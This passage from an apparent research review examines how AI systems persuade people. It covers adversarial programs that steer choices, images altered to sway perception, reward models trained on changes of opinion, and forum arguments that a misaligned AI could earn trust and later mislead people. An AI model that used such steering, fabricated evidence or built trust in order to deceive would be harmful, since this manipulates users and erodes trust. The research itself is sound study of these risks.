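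Still, a poor simulation might be useful if it allowed a large enough search. Suppose its scores correlate at only 0.3 with the real effects of messages. The top-scoring message out of 10,000 would be about 3.9 standard deviations above average in the simulation, so on people it should be about 0.3 × 3.9, or 1.2, standard deviations better than average. That is as good as measuring the real effects of five messages perfectly and choosing the best. The calculation assumes that the correlation holds for the highest scores, where the simulation's mistakes are likely to be concentrated. A careful developer would therefore use the simulation to choose a few dozen candidates and test those on people.

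### How much such methods could add

The advertising experiments give a rough idea of what better selection could achieve. The best of sixteen advertisements is usually about 1.8 standard deviations more effective than the average one. Given the spread that Luke Hewitt and colleagues estimated, a campaign that could identify the best one without error would raise its effect from about 0.8 to 1.5 points in the 2020 presidential election, and from 2.3 to 4.8 points in the 2018 races. Most of that gain might come from familiar features. But all 617 advertisements were campaign videos that supported Democrats or attacked Republicans, so the experiments provide little evidence about what an unfamiliar kind of message, or a long conversation, could do.

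Some forum sceptics doubt that many persuasion methods remain undiscovered. Persuading others has helped humans gain allies and mates for as long as they have lived in groups, so natural selection has had a very long time to improve human persuasion. Selection also favoured wary listeners, since anyone who believed every flatterer would have suffered for it. Mathematical ability faced no comparable selection pressure. On this view, machines should surpass people at mathematics long before they surpass them at persuasion.

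One reply is that natural selection worked under narrow conditions. Our ancestors spoke face to face with a few people they knew, and each learned from a single lifetime of conversations. None could compare the results of ten million conversations or try a thousand versions of a sentence. People also differ greatly in how persuasive they are, which would be surprising if everyone were near a limit. Sceptics answer that cult leaders, the most extreme human examples, relied on drugs, isolation and group pressure as well as words, so they are a poor guide to what a chatbot could do with text.

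Another reply is that people's defences may have gaps. Adversarial examples are pictures with small, carefully chosen changes that make an image-recognition program mislabel them. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, has suggested that human values may have similar weaknesses, which an AI system might trigger even by accident. Defences that evolved against human flatterers might not stop a message unlike anything a human would say. Dai has also imagined a system that finds the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience, so that joining a discussion would put a person's values at risk.

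But people can resist a trick without recognising it. Many already ignore clever arguments from strangers and ask who is speaking and what they stand to gain. A customer who assumes that her bank's chatbot is meant to sell her something can discount everything it writes, including messages that use a method she has never seen. This general distrust might protect people from unknown methods, though it would also make them ignore good advice.

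The forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how distrust could fail. It argues that people will have every reason to trust an AI whose advice is usually excellent, and might not notice the occasional piece of advice that is off, so a salesman is the wrong comparison. Being reliable for a long time and then misleading people is a plausible route to very strong influence, but the method is easy to describe, and con artists use it too. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes is moderately confident that powerful persuasion matters for catastrophic risk but unsure whether to treat it as a threat of its own. Neither case for concern depends on methods that nobody can describe.

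### Whether the methods would resist description

Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. Across their studies, they were no better at predicting what would matter than their subjects were at reporting it. But once they had the results, they could describe the effect well as "people favour the item on the right". They were unsure why it occurred, but anyone could use the description to predict the results of the next survey or rearrange a shop.

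Experiments on persuasion mostly vary something the researchers can already name, so the methods they find are ones people can describe. They therefore provide very little evidence about how common indescribable methods are. Grandmasters seem to have learned chess concepts from AlphaZero's games, which makes it more plausible that such methods exist, but chess has fixed rules, unlike people's responses to messages.

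A simple model shows how training could produce a method that is hard to describe. Suppose that writing a message for the bank involves 500 small choices between two options of wording or order, and that the better option adds 0.02 points to the message's persuasive effect on customers. A message with every choice right would beat one with random choices by 5 points. To detect the effect of a single choice in an ordinary experiment, researchers would need about 16 million people in each group, again assuming a standard deviation of 20 points.

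A learning system can improve its messages without being sure about any single choice. With four million reactions to messages that varied all 500 choices at random, it would pick the better option about 84% of the time, and its messages would gain about 3.4 of the possible 5 points. With 10,000 reactions, it would be right only 52% of the time and gain about 0.2 points. If persuasion works like this, a company with millions of users could find a method that would barely show up in an academic experiment. The model assumes that each choice has the same effect on every customer, regardless of the other choices. If the effects changed with the topic or the season, the system would need far more data, and what it had learned might be out of date by the time it had enough.

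Whether people could describe the result would depend on what the better options had in common. If most of them made the bank sound patient, the instruction "sound patient" would reproduce much of the effect, and a new employee could learn it in an afternoon. If they had nothing in common, the best description would be a list of 500 preferences, about 80 of them wrong. Another program could follow that list, but no salesperson could keep it in mind while talking to a customer.

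## Experiments in which learned systems steered perception, choice and attention

Researchers have done something similar to the imaginary chatbot with 500 small choices, on a smaller scale. They fitted models to people's reactions, searched for inputs that the models predicted would influence people, and tested those inputs on new people. Most of this work involves games, pictures and single sentences rather than conversations, but it gives some idea of what such a search finds and whether a description of the method would pass the four tests of prediction, recognition, reproduction and explanation. The researchers seldom ran these tests themselves, so the answers come mostly from comparing experiments.

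### Steering choices in simple games

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced a competition to influence people's choices in a simple game. A player chooses 100 times between two options on a screen, and each choice wins either a cent or nothing. Competitors decide when each option will pay, but they must assign exactly 25 rewards to each, so neither is better overall. They win by getting players to favour one option, the target.

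Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a program to do the competitor's job. They worked in three steps:

1. They took records of 484 people who had played the game under other reward schedules, and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next choice from the choices and rewards so far.
2. They froze that network and used it as a simulated player. A second program, the adversary, practised against it by reinforcement learning. Before each choice the adversary decided which squares would pay, and it earned a point whenever the simulated player picked the target.
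3. They let the trained adversary set the rewards for 157 new people. The first network followed each person's choices and gave the adversary a running summary of them.

The adversary practised on a simulated player based on human records, because practising on real people from the start would have taken far too many games. New human players then chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76% for the simulated player and the 50% expected if the timing of rewards made no difference. The adversary had also learned something specific to people. Another adversary, trained on a standard learning algorithm instead of human records, got the simulated human to choose the target only 58% of the time.

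Dezfouli and colleagues then examined simulated games to see how the adversary steered players. It rewarded the target early, until the player settled on it. It then placed rewards behind the other square when the player was unlikely to look there, which used up the 25 without the player finding them. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target only occasionally, which saved rewards for later, and did so more often for a while if the player strayed. Some players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try of the other square. For them, the adversary put a reward behind the other square just after they had left it.

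The researchers applied the same three steps to two more games:

| Game | What the adversary controlled | New players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a key for a common shape, hold back for a rare one, 350 times | The order of the shapes | 139 | 11.7 errors per player, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | 209 with a selfish adversary, 155 with a fair one | The selfish adversary earned the most; the fair one left the smallest gap in earnings |

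In the key-pressing game, the adversary never saw how anyone responded. It placed more of the rare shapes late in the session, when people make more mistakes, but kept them spread out, probably because a cluster would have made players more alert. In the investment game, the experimenters tripled whatever the player invested and the adversary chose how much to return. The selfish version used an ordinary confidence trick, repaying generously at first, cutting its repayments sharply once players trusted it, and returning nothing in the last round.

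All these descriptions were drawn from simulations afterwards, and Dezfouli and colleagues did not test whether someone who followed them would get the same results. A hand-written algorithm entered in the original competition comes close to such a test. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes the algorithm, which was based on a hunch that people like regularity. It rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until the player returned to the target. The algorithm assigned the other option's rewards when the player seemed committed to the target, or left them until the end. Its 262 players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the learned adversary's players did.

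So a page of rules that anyone can read had as large an effect as the trained network. The two were tested on separate groups of players, and the network used extra rewards to draw back players who strayed, while the hand-written rules made them wait. But both relied mainly on hiding the other option's rewards, so it seems unlikely that the network had found anything powerful that people could not have put into words. The competition organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that designs based on mathematical models of choice worked best, even though Shani-Narkiss and colleagues beat every other entry using intuition. The conclusion and the win may concern different tracks of the competition, which had one for schedules fixed in advance and another for algorithms that reacted to the player.

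*Attractor Inversion*, a later paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, helps explain why the adversary worked. It modelled players with networks of only four units, small enough for a person to interpret. In the two-square game, the adversary changed how players responded to winning nothing, but had no detectable effect on how they responded to a win. The larger networks that researchers usually fit to such data reproduced the steering but did not reveal this difference.

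The results of these games may not generalise. Dezfouli and colleagues used at most ten units in their models of players, partly so that the predictions would hold up in unfamiliar situations. An adversary trained on such a simple model can exploit only simple habits, which are the ones people are most likely to be able to describe.

### Pictures that people misjudge

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested on 38 viewers whether people are fooled by adversarial examples, pictures altered so that image-recognition programs mislabel them. For some years most researchers had assumed that people were immune. The team gave ten image-recognition networks an extra layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs until the networks mistook a cat for a dog, or a spider for a snake. No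 pixel changed by more than 32 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Viewers saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flashing patterns, and pressed one of two buttons to say what it was.

Any clutter added to a picture could make it harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested the same changes turned upside down before being added to the photograph. People made more mistakes when the changes were the right way up. In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, a viewer might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Viewers chose the answer the networks had been steered towards more than half the time. This bias was clear in the fastest third of responses and too small to detect in the slowest third. With no time limit, people generally saw what was in the picture.

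An overlapping team then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two slightly different versions of one photograph and asked, for example, which picture of an omelette looked more like a cat. Across three experiments with nearly 400 people each, people chose the version that the networks scored higher for the category in question about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance. Even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels, they chose it 52% of the time. An image-recognition network that was not used to make the pictures chose it 85% of the time.

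Both experiments recorded viewers' choices but not their explanations, so they don't establish how well viewers could have explained those choices. They probably couldn't have explained them well, because people who notice the changes at all usually take them for noise, and almost nobody could say what makes one picture of an omelette more catlike than another.

Elsayed and colleagues reported, as an informal observation, that the changes to the images tended to break up or sharpen the edges of objects and to alter textures. Veerabadran and colleagues measured edges directly. When people chose between pictures made by two kinds of network, they tended to prefer the one whose changes contained stronger edges, with a correlation of 0.16. That would account for less than 3% of the variation in people's preferences. Much of the rest is noise in people's answers, but "stronger edges" clearly leaves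 out a lot.

By the four tests, this is the best candidate so far for a method that people cannot describe. Nobody has a rule for looking at two pictures of omelettes and predicting which one strangers will call more catlike. A programmer can state the procedure exactly: change each pixel slightly in whatever direction makes the networks more confident of "cat". But people can't use the procedure without running the networks, and it doesn't help them understand which changes work.

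The effect is also tiny, and bigger effects may be easier to describe. Elsayed and colleagues note that when engineers alter a picture so that it fools networks from many angles, the changes often start to look like recognizable things. In one, a cat that networks label as a computer has gained features that look like computer parts. The evidence is a handful of striking pictures, but if the pattern holds generally, changes strong enough to work on many kinds of viewer would tend to be ones that people can see and name.

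Researchers also dispute how far people and networks agree. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* looks at more conspicuous images, such as a bright orange curve that a network confidently labels a volcano. If people have to choose between "volcano" and something that looks nothing like an orange curve, they will choose "volcano" because it fits better. The researchers therefore offered alternatives that also fit the curve, including a lighter and a table lamp. They argue that the agreement is weak and depends on which images and answers the experimenter picks. This objection has less force against Veerabadran and colleagues, who got different answers about the same pair of pictures by changing the question, so people were responding to something specific in how the pictures had been altered.

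### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

A search through text has produced much larger effects, but on brain activity rather than opinion. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences and measured activity in the language network, a set of brain regions that respond to language. They then fitted a simple model that predicted this activity from the numbers that GPT2-XL, an early language model, calculates for each sentence.

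Next they used the model to rank about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other sources, and took the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest. In three new readers, the high-scoring sentences produced a response 86% stronger than ordinary sentences did, and the low-scoring ones a response 98% weaker. The effects were much smaller, at 13% stronger and 57% weaker, when four other people read the sentences in blocks of one type.

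The model's predictions for sentences it had not trained on had a correlation of only 0.38 with the measured activity, though noise in the scans limited even a perfect model to about 0.56. The model could still find extreme sentences because it had so many to choose from. A large search might make up for poor simulated users in the same way.

Searching among human-written sentences worked better than inventing new ones. In a side experiment, the researchers started with random sentences and changed them step by step to push the predicted response up or down. The results often read like lists of words. Those meant to raise activity raised it by 57%, but those meant to lower it failed, probably because the model had never learned how people respond to word lists.

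Unlike the altered photographs, the high-scoring and low-scoring sentences look different even to someone unfamiliar with the experiment. The high-scoring ones include "Turin loves me not, nor will." and "Jiffy Lube of -- of therapies, yes." The low-scoring ones include "We were sitting on the couch." and "They went up the stairs together." After seeing a few of each, most readers could probably sort new sentences correctly, which would count as passing the recognition test.

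To find out what made the difference, Tuckute and colleagues had people rate sentences on ten properties. The two that mattered most were how surprising the words were and how well formed the sentence was. The researchers had listed both properties in advance, so the search had found strong examples of features that linguists already knew how to describe. Someone who had read the findings could also write more sentences like these, though it is not known whether they would work as well as the selected ones. Strong activity in the language network does not show that a reader agrees with a sentence. The reader may be working harder to make sense of it, as with "Turin loves me not, nor will."

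### Advertisements trained on clicks

The largest experiment of this kind took place on Facebook, and it is the only one here in which a language model trained on people's reactions wrote messages for the general public. Advertisers on the site can use a tool that suggests variations on their own text. Its first versions imitated examples written by another language model or hired writers following instructions such as "make actionable", "empathize" and "pose as a question". *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement called AdLlama, which Meta, Facebook's owner, trained on clicks.

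Meta trained a reward model on pairs of ad texts, based on which text in each pair had attracted more clicks per view, then used the model for reinforcement learning. The data came from advertisers who had tested several texts with the same picture and audience, so only the wording differed.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or the best imitation model. Those with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view, an increase that would raise a click rate of 3% to 3.2%. The published p-value of 0.03 is only just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. It implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 13%, so the real gain could be very small or twice the estimate.

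Better wording may not explain the whole gain either. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use and could edit them, and those with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations. Facebook's delivery system favours whichever variation performs best, so having more to choose from could in itself have raised the click rate. This hardly matters to the company, but it makes the 6.7% a poor measure of how persuasive the model's sentences had become.

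During training, AdLlama developed one tendency that is easy to describe: it drifted towards long advertisements, so the researchers added a penalty for length. A click rate alone does not show what else changed in the text. Recognition and reproduction tests could, if analysts compared AdLlama's rewrites with the imitation model's.

AdLlama may well have learned mostly familiar techniques. Its reward model was trained on human advertisers' texts, so it could rank the techniques people already use but had little basis for scoring untried ones. A company that kept retraining on people's responses to the model's own advertisements would gradually overcome that limit.

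Other engineers avoid the problem by choosing the techniques in advance. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, built a system that rewrites news headlines using ten named devices, such as withholding part of the story, asking a question or stressing an emotional angle. They treat clickbait as overuse of these devices. To give the system examples of overuse, they had a language model exaggerate headlines from the news agency Reuters, which produced lines such as "You won't believe the impact of North Carolina's bathroom law." They did not use readers' clicks in the training. An editor can tell exactly which device the system is using and reduce its use, but a system like this will never discover a new device. Methods that extract describable features from records of headline tests might find one, since they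 start from what readers did.

### From a click to a belief

None of these experiments changed anyone's mind about something they cared about. Players had no prior preference for the left-hand square, and participants had no settled opinion on which omelette looked more like a cat. A slight push can decide the answer when people are nearly indifferent, but the same push might do nothing to a customer who has thought for years about where to keep her savings. Both papers on altered photographs raise the possibility of making a politician look more trustworthy in this way, but the pictures tested showed only everyday things such as animals, vegetables and bottles.

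Clicks are also an imprecise sign of what someone thinks, since people may click out of curiosity or annoyance. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, but purchases are so rare that the data were too noisy.

Time to think also seems to matter. The strongest picture effects occurred only when people saw the image for less than a tenth of a second, and with unlimited viewing the effect shrank to a few percentage points. Someone deciding about savings can sleep on it, ask a friend and compare other banks. Each of these gives them a chance to notice a bad reason, though also more time to be convinced by a good one.

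The two-square game is closer to persuasion than it looks, because thinking harder would not have helped players much. They were trying to work out which square paid better, and the target square had paid better in the turns they had seen. The adversary controlled that evidence, and the players drew a sensible conclusion from it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' hand-written rules worked in much the same way, and they cost players money. Players who kept trying both options won about 28 cents, and the rest won about 25.

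A chatbot that chooses which true facts to mention controls the evidence in the same way, but less completely, because the bank's customer can look up the withdrawal penalty without its help. In the game, a player could learn about the other square only by giving up a turn.

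## What makes language models persuasive

Conversations with language models can change people's political opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with people in Britain and measured what made some models more persuasive than others. Most of the methods they compared came from earlier research on persuasion, but they also trained a reward model on participants' changes of opinion, without giving it a list of tactics.

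### How the experiments worked

Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people took part in the three experiments, some more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Each time, they rated one of 707 political positions, such as that Britain should let the police use live facial recognition in public, on three 0–100 questions. They then chatted with a model instructed to win them over without revealing that aim, and answered the same questions again. Most people in the control groups instead chatted about something non-political, such as dogs or working from home. Participants earned their payment after two turns, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

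In the first experiment, talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.8 points, while reading a 200-word message from it moved them by 6.1. A month later, the effects were 3.2 and 3.0 points. These estimates are imprecise, but most of the extra effect of talking seems to have worn off, while about half the effect of reading remained.

### Instructions, size and personal details

The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight instructions, seven of which described a strategy. The table compares each strategy with the basic instruction, "be as persuasive as you can", and gives the average number of fact-checkable claims the models made in the last experiment.

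| Instruction | Effect compared with the basic instruction (points) | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mix any of the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Argue like a professional debater | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories about people | −0.02 | 6.9 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
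| Listen at length before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

Models instructed to give facts moved opinions by 10.6 points in total, compared with 8.3 for models given the basic instruction. Listening at length and appealing to moral values made the models less persuasive, though human canvassers have used both techniques with some success. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these techniques may work less well when an AI uses them, for instance because people do not believe that it understands them.

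Larger models were more persuasive. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power to train a model on text adds about 1.6 points. Developers then train the model further to make it a useful assistant, and this later training can matter more than size. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. Outsiders cannot see what OpenAI changed between them.

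Personal information made the model more persuasive, but by much less than many people had feared. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In others, they also used details such as age, education and political party to train the model or choose its replies. Across these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than one point.

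This counts against the idea that a system could gain much by learning which tactic suits which kind of person. But a model given no information about a person can still learn from what they type. If a participant complains about the cost of a policy, any competent model will start talking about cost. The experiments measured how much it helps to know such things in advance, but not how much persuasion depends on responding to the person during the conversation.

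### Claim density

Because of the pattern in the table, Hackenburg and colleagues focused on claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. They used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.87 with the average counts of two professional fact-checkers.

Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points in persuasion. Across all the conditions in the study (every combination of model, training, instruction and personalisation), claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion, and 75% among models that had their developers' own later training.

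These percentages don't show that the claims persuaded people. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but each instruction changed many things at once. In the instruction to use facts, they also told the model to lead with its strongest evidence, choose facts the person was unlikely to know, cite studies and correct misconceptions. A model that does all this will make both more claims and better ones.

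Two results suggest that the kind of claim matters a lot. In the last experiment, models told to show that other people agreed made nearly three times as many claims as models given the basic instruction, yet were 0.9 points less persuasive. Many of their claims apparently did little to change minds. When neither model was told to focus on facts, xAI's Grok-3 made about ten more claims per conversation than the older GPT-4o. At 0.30 points per claim, ten more claims should have made Grok-3 three points more persuasive, but the difference was only 0.5 points and could have been zero. Also, 73% of Grok-3's claims were rated accurate, compared with 90% of GPT-4o's.

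Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Across the study, an AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions called for facts. The researchers picked out the combinations of model, training and instruction that they predicted would persuade best. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed, but 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

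False claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a model to make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth, it was no more persuasive than a model told to give real facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But when the researchers compared conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive in any of the experiments. The inaccurate claims may appear because models that have to produce dozens of facts run out of good ones.

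### A reward model trained on changes of opinion

To build the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues took fragments from 56,283 conversations in the first experiment, each running from the start of a conversation to the end of one of its turns. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next reply and ratings of the conversation, to make it less likely to memorise quirks of the training data.

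In the later experiments, the reward model chose the best of 12 draft replies at each turn, or of 20 in the last experiment.

This worked well with two Meta models whose weights anyone can download. The reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. The smaller model went from 5.9 points to 9.0, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models from OpenAI and xAI, which their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write drafts that are more alike, so the reward model has less to choose from.

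Imitating successful conversations did not work nearly as well. The researchers trained the open models on about 9,300 conversations in which people had changed their minds more than their backgrounds predicted. This added 0.26 points, which could have been due to chance. People may change their minds more than expected for many reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so most of the conversations the models learned to imitate may not have been especially persuasive.

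The reward model is the part of the study that comes closest to examining persuasion learned from people's reactions. Unlike a model following one of the eight instructions, it could favour any feature of the text that predicted a change of opinion, even one that nobody had a name for.

### The two points that claims do not explain

With the reward model choosing their replies, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues treat this as further evidence that information drives persuasion, but they do not calculate how much of the gain the extra claims could explain. Their published figures allow a rough calculation, which is not in their paper:

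explained by claims = 1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points

unexplained remainder = 2.32 − 0.35 ≈ 1.97 points

On these figures, the extra claims account for about 15% of the gain, and chance is unlikely to explain the rest. Even with the top of the confidence intervals for the number of claims and the value of each claim, and the bottom of the interval for the gain, about 1.4 points remain unexplained. Each claim would have to be worth about 2 points, nearly seven times the estimate, to account for the whole gain.

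The estimate of 0.30 points may not apply to the reward model, though. It comes from comparing instructions, and an instruction that adds facts may also remove stories or attentive questions that would have helped persuade people. The first few facts in a conversation may also persuade more than the twentieth. In another analysis, which held the number of inaccurate claims fixed, the effect of each claim ranged from 0.31 to 1.21 points across the experiments. At 1.21 points, the extra claims would explain 1.4 points of the gain and leave 0.9 points unexplained.

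Participants' own reports lead to a smaller remainder. After each conversation, they rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" from 0 to 100. The reward model raised this rating by 3.28 points for the open models, and in the comparison of instructions, each point of felt learning went with 0.40 points of persuasion. The same sums can be done for the developers' models in the last experiment:

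| Models | Gain from the reward model | Remainder after counting claims | Remainder after felt learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 2.32 | 1.97 | 1.01 |
| Developers' models, last experiment | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

People's ratings of how much they learned may reflect how useful the facts were, which a count of claims doesn't measure. But people gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone whose opinion had shifted for a reason she hadn't noticed might assume she had learned something.

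The remainder could have several ordinary causes. The reward model's input includes the conversation so far, so it could have learned to give higher scores to relevant replies, such as one that states the withdrawal penalty to a customer who fears she will need her savings early. It could also have learned to give higher scores to clearer explanations, stronger evidence or a friendlier tone. People can describe all of these, and none of them would necessarily increase the number of claims.

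The reward model could also have learned many small, unrelated preferences about wording. The published results cannot distinguish this possibility from the ordinary ones. Analysts could test it by comparing the reply that the reward model chose at each turn with the drafts it rejected. If they could describe the difference, a model that followed their description should recover most of the 2 points without the reward model. The researchers have kept the conversations private to protect participants, so outsiders cannot easily run this test.

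The reward model was also limited in how strange its method could be, because it chose among drafts that ordinary language models had written, and all the drafts at a given turn followed the same instruction. It could select an unusual reply but could not develop a style that no model would have produced in a dozen or so attempts. Reinforcement learning does not have this limit because it changes the persuading model itself.

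### Facts and conspiracy theories

Other experiments also suggest that much of AI's persuasive effect comes from facts, even among people who believe conspiracy theories. Many psychologists thought that these theories meet psychological needs, so believers would resist evidence against them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers discuss their theories with GPT-4 Turbo, which replied with evidence tailored to each person. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

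*Just the facts* looked for the cause by giving 1,297 people one of eight versions of the conversation, and the reduction in belief survived most of the changes. As the title suggests, the researchers favour the explanation that the facts persuade people. The persuader's identity does not seem to be essential. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations still reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human.

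It is hard to remove one element of a conversation without changing others. A later version of the paper, *Just the Facts* (2026), analyzes the text from four of the conditions. When the model had to do without facts, its conversations contained about 1.8 standard deviations more stories, metaphors and examples than in the ordinary version. How much the model tried to build rapport and how often it cited experts also differed across the four conditions. Comparing the ordinary version with the one without facts therefore measures the effect of replacing facts with stories as much as the effect of removing facts.

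Relevance may matter here too. Pennycook told the MIT Sloan business school that evidence matters more than researchers had thought, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, researchers recruited 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with a chatbot reduced these beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with a control group, some of whom had read a fact sheet about the shooting. A chatbot can ask people what they doubt, which the writer of a fact sheet has to guess.

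If a model can learn most of what it needs from what the person says in the conversation, personalisation should have only a small effect, as it did in the political experiments. Relevance would then also be a strong candidate to explain the 2 points that the number of claims does not, although no experiment has tested this directly.

### Persuading people to act

Facts seem to matter much less for getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people in Britain to sign real petitions, for example to protect trees or change the voting system. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate page, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. The two experiments had 14,779 participants.

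In the first experiment, people who had talked with a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had talked about something unrelated. In the second, which used newer models and different strategies, the difference was 19.7 points. But the approaches that increased support for a petition the most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

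Correlations based on so few conditions are very uncertain. With eight strategies, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results for individual strategies are more convincing. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but it was the worst of the eight for getting signatures:

| Strategy | Effect on signing (percentage points) |
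|---|---|
| Mix any of the strategies | +23.7 |
| Help the person plan when and how to sign | +21.2 |
| Build up from small commitments to larger ones | +20.6 |
| Give facts about the issue | +16.2 |

Strategies that left people feeling they had learned more also changed their attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. Felt learning was only weakly correlated with signing, at −0.15 and −0.16. An audit that judged a chatbot's persuasiveness by claim density or felt learning could therefore miss most of its effect on behaviour.

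The split may be partly because the models affected supporters and non-supporters differently. In a further analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. Someone who already wants more protection for trees does not need more facts about them, but may need encouragement to fill in the form.

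All eight strategies have names, and even the least effective raised signing by 16 points. The differences between the strategies are much smaller than the effect they share, so that effect may have little to do with which strategy a model used. Every persuasive model had instructions to get the person to sign, whereas people in the control group talked about topics such as recycling before they had a chance to sign. Much of the effect could come from hearing about the petition and being asked to sign it. A control group given a plain explanation of the petition and a polite request to sign would show how much the models added.

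If the same split holds for savings, training on customers' opinions of the five-year account would probably favour a chatbot that explains interest rates well to sceptics. Training on the number of accounts opened might favour one that finds customers who already like the idea and gets them to fill in the form before they close the app.

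## Language models against expert human persuaders

If an AI persuaded people by a method nobody could describe, skilled human persuaders should find it hard to match the AI even after studying it. Contests with human experts can therefore test whether an AI's methods can be described, as well as how persuasive it is, although experts may also lose for reasons that are easy to describe. Until 2025, there was little evidence that AI was more persuasive than human experts.

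### Earlier comparisons

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models directly with human persuaders. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, that is 0.4 points, and the top of the interval is about 2 points.

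The studies' results varied much more than chance would explain. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. None used a model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the search for studies ended in May 2025. After Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model and topic, the AI seemed to have an advantage in conversations, but they estimated six coefficients from twelve results and warn that the pattern may be noise.

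Some individual studies have found AI as persuasive as humans, or more so. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* describes an experiment with 4,955 people in which GPT-4's messages about divisive American issues rivalled those of professional persuaders. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports an experiment in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human debaters in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties.

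In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for succeeding, because people who volunteer for online studies may not try very hard to persuade a stranger. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

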